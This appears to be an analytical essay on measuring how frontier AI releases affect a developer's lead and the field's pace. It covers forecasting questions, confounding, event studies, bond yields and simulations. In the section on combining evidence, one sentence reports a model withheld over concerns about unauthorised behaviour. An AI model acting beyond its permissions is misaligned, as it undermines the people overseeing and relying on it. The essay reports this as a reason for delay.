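OpenAI never published the number of forecasters, the questions, the indicators or the size of the predicted effects. So readers can't tell whether the forecasters expected a six-month delay to slow the field by a week or by six months, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the predictions against what happened. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates. Neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer appears to have published a similar exercise since.

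### Questions with checkable answers

"Will this release accelerate AI?" is a poor question for forecasters, because people could still disagree about the answer years later. A usable question names an indicator that somebody will measure, a date, and a rule for deciding the answer. To estimate an effect, it also has to come in a pair. A developer that could release a model in March 2027 might ask:

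- If we release the model to the general public by 31 March 2027, what will be the highest ECI score of any other developer's public model on 31 December 2027?
- If we don't release it before 1 October 2027, what will that score be?

The rule has to specify the version of ECI, since Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026. It also has to define "general public", or forecasters won't know how to treat a release to selected partners. If the developer releases the model in June, neither condition holds, so both questions are void. Similar pairs of questions could cover the date when a rival first passes the model's score, which concerns the lead, or the number of days outside testers get with a rival's next model, which concerns racing.

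The rule for deciding whether a predicted event has happened can determine what a forecast measures. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses a question about when the first general AI system will arrive, taken from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. To count, a single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on several tests of knowledge. A breakthrough in automating AI research might barely change the predicted date if forecasters expect robotics to be the last obstacle.

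Another Metaculus question asks whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. Its forecast has stayed above 95% since the autumn of 2023, so further evidence of progress can hardly raise it. Questions are most useful while forecasters are still unsure of the answer.

### When the same facts drive the release and the pace

The difference between the two conditional forecasts can be a badly wrong estimate of the release's effect, even if both forecasts are perfect.

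Suppose there is an even chance that a developer's rivals are close behind. If they are, the developer releases its model with a probability of 80%, and the frontier gains 20 points over the next year whether it releases or not. If they are far behind, it releases with a probability of 20%, and the frontier gains 10 points either way. The release has no effect at all. But a release makes it 80% likely that rivals are close, so a perfect forecaster would predict:

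gain if released = 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 points

gain if delayed = 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 points

The six-point difference exists only because a release is a sign that rivals are close, and those rivals would have pushed the frontier forward anyway. The same kind of error can make a delay seem to speed up progress. If a developer withholds only its most exceptional models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, a delay is a sign that progress is already fast.

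OpenAI's description suggests that its forecasters judged the effect of each change directly, which avoids this error if they reason well. But such a judgement can't be scored, because we never see what would have happened under the other release plan. A conditional forecast can be scored whenever its condition comes true, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the change.

### Getting closer to the effect

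Question writers can improve on this by adding the suspected common cause to the condition. In the example, forecasters could predict separately for the case where a rival is within two months of the developer and the case where none is. They would predict 20 points in one case and 10 in the other, with or without the release, and so correctly find no effect. This works only for causes the question writers have thought of, and each new yes-or-no cause doubles the number of questions.

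Deciding at random removes the bias from all common causes at once. Suppose a developer considers two launch dates equally safe. It announces a 10% chance that a public draw will choose the date; otherwise, it will decide as usual. Forecasters then predict the frontier's gain if the draw picks the earlier date and if it picks the later one. The draw is independent of the rivals' position, so both forecasts are 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 points, and the difference is correctly zero.

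The drawback is that the questions are void 90% of the time, which gives forecasters less reason to work on them. A developer also shouldn't let a random draw choose a date that it considers dangerous. Publicity would be easier to randomise than timing, and OpenAI's forecasters thought publicity mattered.

Forecasters could also predict near-term steps, such as whether a named rival will announce a launch within 30 days, or whether it will publish its safety report on the day of that launch. The answers arrive within weeks, so people can check forecasters' accuracy before relying on their longer-term predictions. Other events also have less time to affect the outcome. But a rival that announces a launch sooner hasn't necessarily sped up its research, so these answers show only part of how a release affects the pace of AI progress.

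A conditional tree joins such steps together. Suppose forecasters think a rival would match a model in five months if it could distil it successfully and in eight months if it couldn't. They put the chance of successful distillation at 60% if the developer releases the model and 10% if it doesn't:

time to match if released = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2 months

time to match if withheld = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7 months

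The release therefore brings the rival forward by 1.5 months. If the chance of distillation after release were 30% instead of 60%, the figure would be only 0.6 months, so better evidence about distillation would be worth gathering. The tree doesn't control for common causes, though, and rivals that manage to distil a model may be the stronger ones, which would have caught up quickly without distillation.

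### How well forecasters have done

Predictions about AI often have errors larger than the effects that a developer would want to detect. The forecasting company FutureSearch published an example in *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era*. In June 2026 it had predicted that Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro around 1 July, with an 80% interval ending on 6 August. The model still wasn't out on 5 August, when FutureSearch forecast that Gemini 4 would reach the general public around 15 June 2027, with an 80% interval starting on 15 March. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, eight months before the central date and five months before the interval began.

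The reasoning behind the forecast was sensible. Google had started pretraining only in late July, training runs of that size take a hundred days or more, and later training and a federal review would add months. After its first miss, FutureSearch had also concluded that delays were normal at Google. But industry watchers who expected a launch in November or December were much closer.

Argon first appeared in ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index, and on 16 October FutureSearch predicted that a Gemini model would first reach the top around November 2027. Gemini 4 Carbon reached it twelve days after that prediction, though Google had restricted access to the model. FutureSearch did better on a less precise question, where it gave a 72% chance that Gemini 4 would rank in the top five before 2028. All these forecasts concern one company and rest partly on the same view of it, so they are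 weaker evidence about forecasters in general than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

Forecasters who extend past trends have a different weakness, because a trend doesn't show when it will break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* admits to having "completely failed to anticipate" the jump to Mythos Preview in April 2026 after working from the roughly three-month doubling of METR's time horizons.

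Larger panels reduce the influence of one person's view. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study with several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, says the participants were 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would progress. The study is good evidence of what experts believed, but it is too recent to show how accurate they are.

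A forecaster can get dates wrong and still estimate an effect correctly. Suppose a forecaster expects a rival to match a model in 14 months if the developer releases it and 16 if it doesn't, and the true figures are 6 and 8. Both forecasts are eight months too long, but the estimated effect of two months is right. However, only one of the two dates will ever be observed, so a good record on dates shows skill at predicting what will happen, which is only indirect evidence of skill at judging what would have happened otherwise.

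### Event studies

Investors make related predictions with their own money, and market prices record changes of mind day by day. Economists measure these changes with event studies, which compare a share's return around some news with the return it would normally have had:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market

The expected return depends on the share's beta, or how many per cent it typically moves when the whole market moves by 1%. On Monday 27 January 2025, investors sold technology shares because of DeepSeek's R1. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, report that Morningstar's index of the US market fell 1.45% and that the chip designer Nvidia fell 17%. With an illustrative beta of 2, and ignoring Nvidia's small average daily gain:

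expected return = 2 × (−1.45%) = −2.9%

abnormal return = −17% − (−2.9%) = −14.1%

Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value that day (McKenna 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). By this calculation, roughly $500 billion of the loss was abnormal.

The market index is a flawed benchmark here because Nvidia was large enough to drag it down. Milwaukee Independent reported that most American shares rose that day and that the Dow Jones index, which depends less on large technology companies, gained 0.7%. Using the Dow as the benchmark with the same beta, Nvidia's expected return is +1.4% and its abnormal return is −18.4%.

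Choosing the date is harder. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A study of the two days after the release would have missed most of the reaction, while one that picks 27 January because prices fell that day is bound to find a large reaction. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 20 and 27 January as separate events in its calendar of releases, which gives R1 extra weight in any average over the list.

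Even a well-measured abnormal return can have several explanations. The losses of January 2025 were concentrated among suppliers of computing hardware, and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%. Market commentators attributed part of the fall to DeepSeek's claims of very cheap training. Companies that use AI did well. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that US firms with high exposure to generative AI earned an abnormal return 1.2% higher than firms with low exposure. These movements suggest that investors expected AI to become cheaper, which helps its users and might reduce spending on chips. They don't show whether investors expected the frontier to advance faster.

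When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia fell by only 4.6%. This doesn't mean that investors thought K3 was less of a threat to the American lead, because prices react only to the part of the news that is a surprise:

observed move = full effect × (1 − probability that investors had already given the event)

If an event would lower a share price by 10% and investors already thought it 80% likely, the price falls by only 2% when it happens. After R1, investors had good reason to expect more strong Chinese models.

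Prediction markets, where people bet on events, can help estimate that earlier probability. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that a market on the week of GPT-5's release began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch.

### Bond yields around model releases

Share prices depend on both how fast AI improves and who will profit from it. Andrews and Farboodi therefore studied US government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any AI company. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures, so yields fall when bond prices rise.

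The study covered 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. At some maturities, bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began before the release, perhaps because outside testers and partners already had access to the model.

Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how likely such a pattern was to arise by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After correcting for testing many bonds, they found a 3.9% probability of a result this extreme by chance for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. For 30 days on either side, the probability was 13.2%, too high to rule out luck.

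This test assumes that companies don't time their releases in response to one another, so racing would undermine it. A second version keeps the real release dates and instead shifts the bond data backwards and forwards in time. It gave 8% for the short window and 15% for the long one, but could not include any release after 7 July 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell significantly only around the 17. Dropping any one release left the results similar, so a single crisis or policy announcement is less likely to have produced them.

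If investors were responding to faster AI progress, the fall in yields is surprising, because standard theory predicts that hopes of rapid growth raise them. A simple version of that theory implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the effect is large and the model's assumptions are implausible. Yields also didn't rise around the 13 supposedly disappointing releases, perhaps because those releases weren't really bad news. The forecast probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly around them on average.

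Björkegren's results make it harder to interpret the falls in yields as a response to news about the pace of AI progress. Working from an earlier version of the study, he added open-weight models, bringing the sample to 24 closed and 23 open models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the combined effect was close to zero. Yet open and closed models use similar technology, and their releases moved the forecast date for general AI in similar ways. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved that date earlier and those that moved it later. A model's distance from the frontier made no meaningful difference either.

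Investors may instead care about who will collect the profits, or how much companies will borrow to run open models themselves. Björkegren also suggests markets might be responding to a race between open and closed systems. That race would be over capability, and neither study measures whether developers cut safety work.

### What interest rates can rule out

The level of interest rates, as opposed to their movement around releases, may show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. The standard formula is:

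real interest rate = impatience + σ × growth rate

Here σ (sigma) measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises and falls, and impatience includes the risk of death. With impatience at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

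That comparison treats growth as certain, and adding uncertainty weakens the signal a great deal. Suppose investors give a 10% chance to 30% growth that lasts until the bond is repaid, and otherwise expect 2%. In the fast-growing world they will be thousands of times richer in 30 years, so a dollar repaid then is worth almost nothing to them. The bond is therefore worth about 10% less today, and spreading that loss over 30 years gives:

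rise in the 30-year rate = −ln(1 − probability) / 30

A 10% probability raises the rate from 3% to 3.35%, and a 50% probability raises it to 5.3%. The same formula applies to the chance of extinction within 30 years, because a bond is worth nothing if nobody is alive to be repaid.

The 30-year real rate had reached 2.75% by March 2026, its highest in 20 to 25 years, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). If AI had caused the whole rise since 2022, the formula would put the probability at about 29%. But Halperin thinks monetary policy probably explains the increase since the pandemic, and borrowing to build data centres may have added to it. He concludes that markets aren't confidently predicting 30% growth within a few decades, but concedes that 5% growth, though extraordinary for the United States, would be hard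 to detect in interest rates.

Other economists dispute the link between growth and rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca in which households are unequal and AI shifts wealth towards those who own risky assets. The households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds gain little and want more protection, so the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. His earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives the opposite result, with rates rising well before any breakthrough as households compete for wealth. Low rates are therefore evidence against fast growth only if Chow and colleagues' account of saving is roughly right.

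Kung, Lustig and Paron offer a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would raise US tax revenue, making government debt safer and lowering the yield investors demand. Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the price of insurance against a US default and found no clear pattern around releases.

### Pace, lead and racing in market prices

Of the three quantities, bond prices are mainly evidence about the pace, and only rough evidence. They could show that investors had become nearly certain of an economic transformation, but nobody could tell from them whether the frontier gains 14 or 28 ECI points a year, especially when experts who agree about the pace still disagree about its economic effects.

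Share prices are better suited to measuring a company's lead, because a company that falls behind should lose value relative to its rivals. Alphabet, Google's parent, fell by about 5% on 5 August 2026, when it reorganised its AI leadership and Jeff Dean and other senior researchers left. FutureSearch believes that investors were worried about the timing of Google's next models, not about the departures, but we can't tell from the price alone whether that is right. No one knows how many months of lead a 5% fall represents, either. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose lead mattered most, had no listed shares at the time.

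Market prices are least useful for studying racing. Chip suppliers' shares might jump after a model release because investors expect rivals to spend more on computing power, or because of customer demand. If a company dropped two weeks of safety testing, the decision would rarely be public, and investors might not value the company any less even if they knew.

An event study also measures the effect of news, both that a model exists and that rivals can use it. Two events in 2026 partly separate these effects. Investors learned what Anthropic could build when it announced Mythos Preview in April, and they learned that everyone would have access to something similar when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. The abnormal returns of listed competitors in June would be the better estimate of the effect of the release itself, if investors hadn't already expected it.

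## Combining the evidence into an estimate for one decision

Share prices, forecasts and past leads each supply part of what a developer needs to know before it releases a model. Such decisions are now common. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks, because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. A developer has to combine all three kinds of evidence in one calculation to estimate how a release would affect its lead.

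### A release worked through

All the inputs in this example are invented. A developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and without a release it would still be six months ahead in a year. If it releases its model, there is a 50% chance that the rival copies enough to save two months of work. The release also attracts investment that makes rivals 10% faster, while revenue and user data make the leader 5% faster. Over 12 months:

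loss to copying = 0.5 × 2 = 1 month

loss to rivals' faster pace = 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 months

gain from the leader's faster pace = 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months

lead after a year = 6 − 1 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 4.4 months

The release therefore shortens the lead by 1.6 months, measured in progress at the old pace. A rival that now works 10% faster would cover the remaining 4.4 months of progress in 4.0 months.

In practice, an analyst would take the starting lead from a capability index, the effect of copying from studies of past releases, and the changes in pace from conditional forecasts. None of these sources gives an exact figure. The 4.4-month estimate is also an average of two outcomes, because the lead falls to 3.4 months if copying succeeds and to 5.4 months if it fails.

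### Ranges instead of single values

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the result is. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, decides at random whether copying succeeds, and calculates the lead. It repeats this many thousands of times and records how often each result occurs. In this example, every value within a range is equally likely. The last column gives the change in the expected lead when one input moves across its whole range and the others stay at their central values.

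| Invented input | Central value | Range | Change in expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting lead | 6 months | 4 to 8 | 4.0 months |
| Chance that copying succeeds | 50% | 20% to 80% | 1.2 months |
| Time that copying saves | 2 months | 0.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 months |
| Rivals' extra pace | 10% | 0% to 20% | 2.4 months |
| Leader's extra pace | 5% | 0% to 10% | 1.2 months |

The average lead after a year is still 4.4 months, but the middle 90% of runs range from 1.2 to 7.3 months. The effect of the release ranges from a loss of 4.2 months to a gain of 0.4, and it lengthens the lead in about 13% of runs.

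The starting lead affects the final lead most, but it doesn't change the effect of the release, because the developer starts with the same lead whether or not it releases. A developer can therefore be very unsure how far ahead it is and still have a usable estimate of how much a release would shorten its lead. Among the other inputs, the rivals' extra pace matters most, but this ranking depends on the range used for each input. If the developer knew that rivals would speed up by 8% to 12%, varying that input across its range would change the lead by only half a month, and it would matter least.

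Varying one input at a time can also hide how the effect of one input depends on another. Raising the chance of copying from 20% to 80% increases the expected time saved by 1.2 months if copying saves two months of work, but by 2.1 months if it saves 3.5. Varying inputs separately is still common. Among 18 papers in economics and finance, the review *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) counted eight sensitivity analyses that varied inputs one at a time and five that varied them together.

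A simulation varies all the inputs together. It can also show how much of the uncertainty, measured as variance, would disappear on average if one input were known exactly. In this example, knowing whether copying will succeed would remove 51% of the uncertainty about the release's effect, and knowing the rivals' extra pace would remove 24%. But nobody can know beforehand whether copying will succeed, and learning its exact probability would remove only 6%. A developer with time for one study should therefore examine how past releases changed investment in rivals.

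Tadepalli's simulation of self-sustaining AI progress shows why central values can mislead. Progress sustains itself only if two returns both exceed 1. With every input at its central value, the smaller return is just above 1. Across 200,000 draws, the median of the smaller return is 0.99, because a low value of either one is enough to bring it below 1.

The release example treats its inputs as unrelated, but they may be related. An unusually good model might be both easier to learn from and more valuable to copy. If the chance of copying and the time copying saves rose and fell together perfectly, the expected loss to copying would be 1.15 months instead of 1.

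### The lead and the pace of the field

The leader stays ahead in more than 99% of the runs, so the frontier advances at the leader's pace. With the release, the frontier makes 12.6 months of progress in a year instead of 12, or 5% more. Rivals make 14.2 months of progress, or 18% more. An estimate of the release's effect on "the pace of AI" has to specify whether that pace is the best model's or the typical developer's.

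The lead and the frontier's pace can also change in different directions:

| Invented case | Lead after a year | Frontier's progress in the year |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 6.0 months | 12.0 months' worth |
| Release, as above | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| Release leads only to copying | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Release makes everyone 10% faster, without copying | 6.0 | 13.2 |
| As above, but serving customers uses research chips and slows the leader by 5% | 3.2 | 11.4 |
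| As above, and the leader works a further 3% faster because its lead has shrunk | 4.8 | 13.0 |

The last two rows start from the release in the second row. In the final row, the leader responds to losing its lead by racing, which restores part of the lead but also speeds up the field. Someone who looked only at the lead would count that as an improvement.

A 5% rise in the frontier's pace would also be very hard to observe. At 14 ECI points a year, it would add 0.7 points, which is less than the margin of error in one model's score.

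### Waiting six months

Suppose the developer keeps improving the model and releases it after six months instead. Copying still costs one month on average, but the changes in pace now last only half the year. If no rival launches first:

lead after a year = 6 − 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 4.7 months

A rival could launch first without matching the withheld model, since it only has to beat the models already on the market. Suppose it does so after three months and attracts more of the investment, so that rivals work 15% faster for nine months and the leader gains nothing:

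lead after a year = 6 − 1 − 1.35 = 3.65 months

If the chance that a rival launches first is 40%, the expected lead from waiting is 0.6 × 4.7 + 0.4 × 3.65 = 4.28 months, about four days less than the 4.4 months after an immediate release. Waiting preserves more of the lead only if that chance is below 0.3 / 1.05, or 29%.

A difference of four days is meaningless with inputs this uncertain. The developer should decide on other grounds, above all how much safer six months of work would make the model. Waiting also slightly reduces progress at the frontier, from 12.6 months' worth to 12.2.

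Delaying training is a different decision, because it slows research directly. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and asked other companies to do the same (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic would lose 1.4 months of lead if all its progress stopped for six weeks while its rivals carried on, and none if they stopped for as long. The actual loss is probably below 1.4 months even if nobody follows, since Anthropic can work on later stages of training during the delay.

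### Sources that share data

Developers will often have several estimates of the same input, and averaging them reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reached the same conclusion for experts. If *n* sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation:

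equivalent independent sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Suppose two indices each average ten benchmarks and have six in common. If the benchmarks' errors are unrelated and equally large, the errors of the two indices have a correlation of 0.6, so averaging them is as accurate as averaging 2 / 1.6 = 1.25 independent indices. Five indices with the same overlap between each pair are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 1.7. If each index alone measures a lead to within two months, the average of the two is accurate to within 1.8 months, compared with 1.4 months for two independent indices.

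This formula uses the correlation between errors, which is harder to measure than the correlation between scores. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but much of that reflects real differences between models. Almost any test would rank GPT-2 below Claude Opus 4.5, and that agreement doesn't indicate a shared error.

Epoch AI described the 2024 acceleration on ECI as consistent with the smaller one in METR's time horizons. But the two measures cover many of the same models, and Epoch AI's correlation analysis includes METR's time horizons and describes all the benchmarks it covers as inputs to ECI. The agreement is therefore some evidence of an acceleration, but much weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

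Disagreement between overlapping sources can be more informative than agreement, because it has to come from the parts they don't share. Anthropic's index includes Epoch's public data, but Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview was about on trend on Epoch's ECI, while on Anthropic's index it represented six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, and ECI more mathematics. Averaging the two results would hide that difference.

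Readers can check an index for overlap when it publishes its contents, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does. In the November 2026 version, two benchmarks from the Terminal-Bench family make up 10% of the index under coding and 15% under science, so those two categories are not fully separate evidence.

### Choosing the weights

A standard method, published by Bates and Granger in 1969, weights the sources to minimise the expected squared error of the combined estimate. Suppose one source is typically off by one month and another by two. If their errors are uncorrelated, the better source gets 80% of the weight. If the correlation is 0.6, it gets 108% and the other gets −8%, because the weaker source is then useful mainly for indicating the error they share.

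Such weights are risky when nobody knows the correlation well. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review over 50 years of research and find that simple averages are hard to beat, even though calculated weights should do better in theory. In one large forecasting competition, a simple average came third for yearly data. They also warn that combining forecasts is unlikely to help if they all use much the same information.

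A practical compromise is to average related sources first, then average the results across groups. Suppose two indices built on the same benchmarks put a lead at 8.0 and 8.4 months, and a panel of forecasters who used neither index puts it at 4. A simple average of all three gives 6.8 months but counts the benchmarks twice. Averaging the indices first gives 8.2, and averaging that with the panel's figure gives 6.1. Sources that share an assumption, such as algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, belong in one group even if their data differ. The final range should still include both 4 and 8.2 months, because averaging doesn't explain why the estimates differ.

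### What a published estimate should contain

A reader should first check what an estimate compares the decision with. "The release will shorten our lead by 1.6 months" is incomplete unless it adds "compared with keeping the model private for the whole year, after which we would still be six months ahead". The forecast of what would happen without the release can be as doubtful as the estimated loss. Parrack (2026) suggests in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American developer's computing power might let it do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart of equal capability. If total progress were that much faster, the American lead would grow by almost 11 months a year without a release. Measured leads haven't grown that quickly, perhaps because rivals copy or because faster research doesn't speed up total progress in proportion.

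The estimate should state the version of the index, the date of the data, and whether it counts from public release or first internal use. It should also give the results of other reasonable fits, which can differ far more than the headline figure suggests, as with METR's estimate for Anthropic. Published code, such as Tadepalli's, lets others try their own assumptions. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce influential AI forecasts or test them against other assumptions.

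The estimate should include a separate line for unreleased models, even if the estimator can only write that they had no access to them. Outside assessors should also disclose what they could not examine. Globaia reports that Anthropic planned a check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped it before METR had reached conclusions.

Readers should know what the person making an estimate stands to gain from it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that coordinated slowing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead in AI. His company would benefit if its rivals slowed too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, advocates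 an international agreement to slow down. These interests don't make either claim false, but a good way to test a conclusion is to check whether it still holds with inputs an opponent would choose.

Finally, the estimator should set a date for checking the parts of the estimate, since the effect itself can't be checked. After a year, the developer in the example could compare the actual lead with the predicted 4.4 months, look for evidence of copying, and find out whether rivals' investment rose as expected. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, found that errors in combined economic forecasts often persist from one period to the next, and that adding about half of the last error to the next forecast improves it. If the lead turned out to be 3.4 months, one month shorter than predicted, and the next calculation gave 5.0, the corrected forecast would be 4.5. One release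 is too few to show that the errors persist, so a developer should record its predictions for every major model, including those it withholds.
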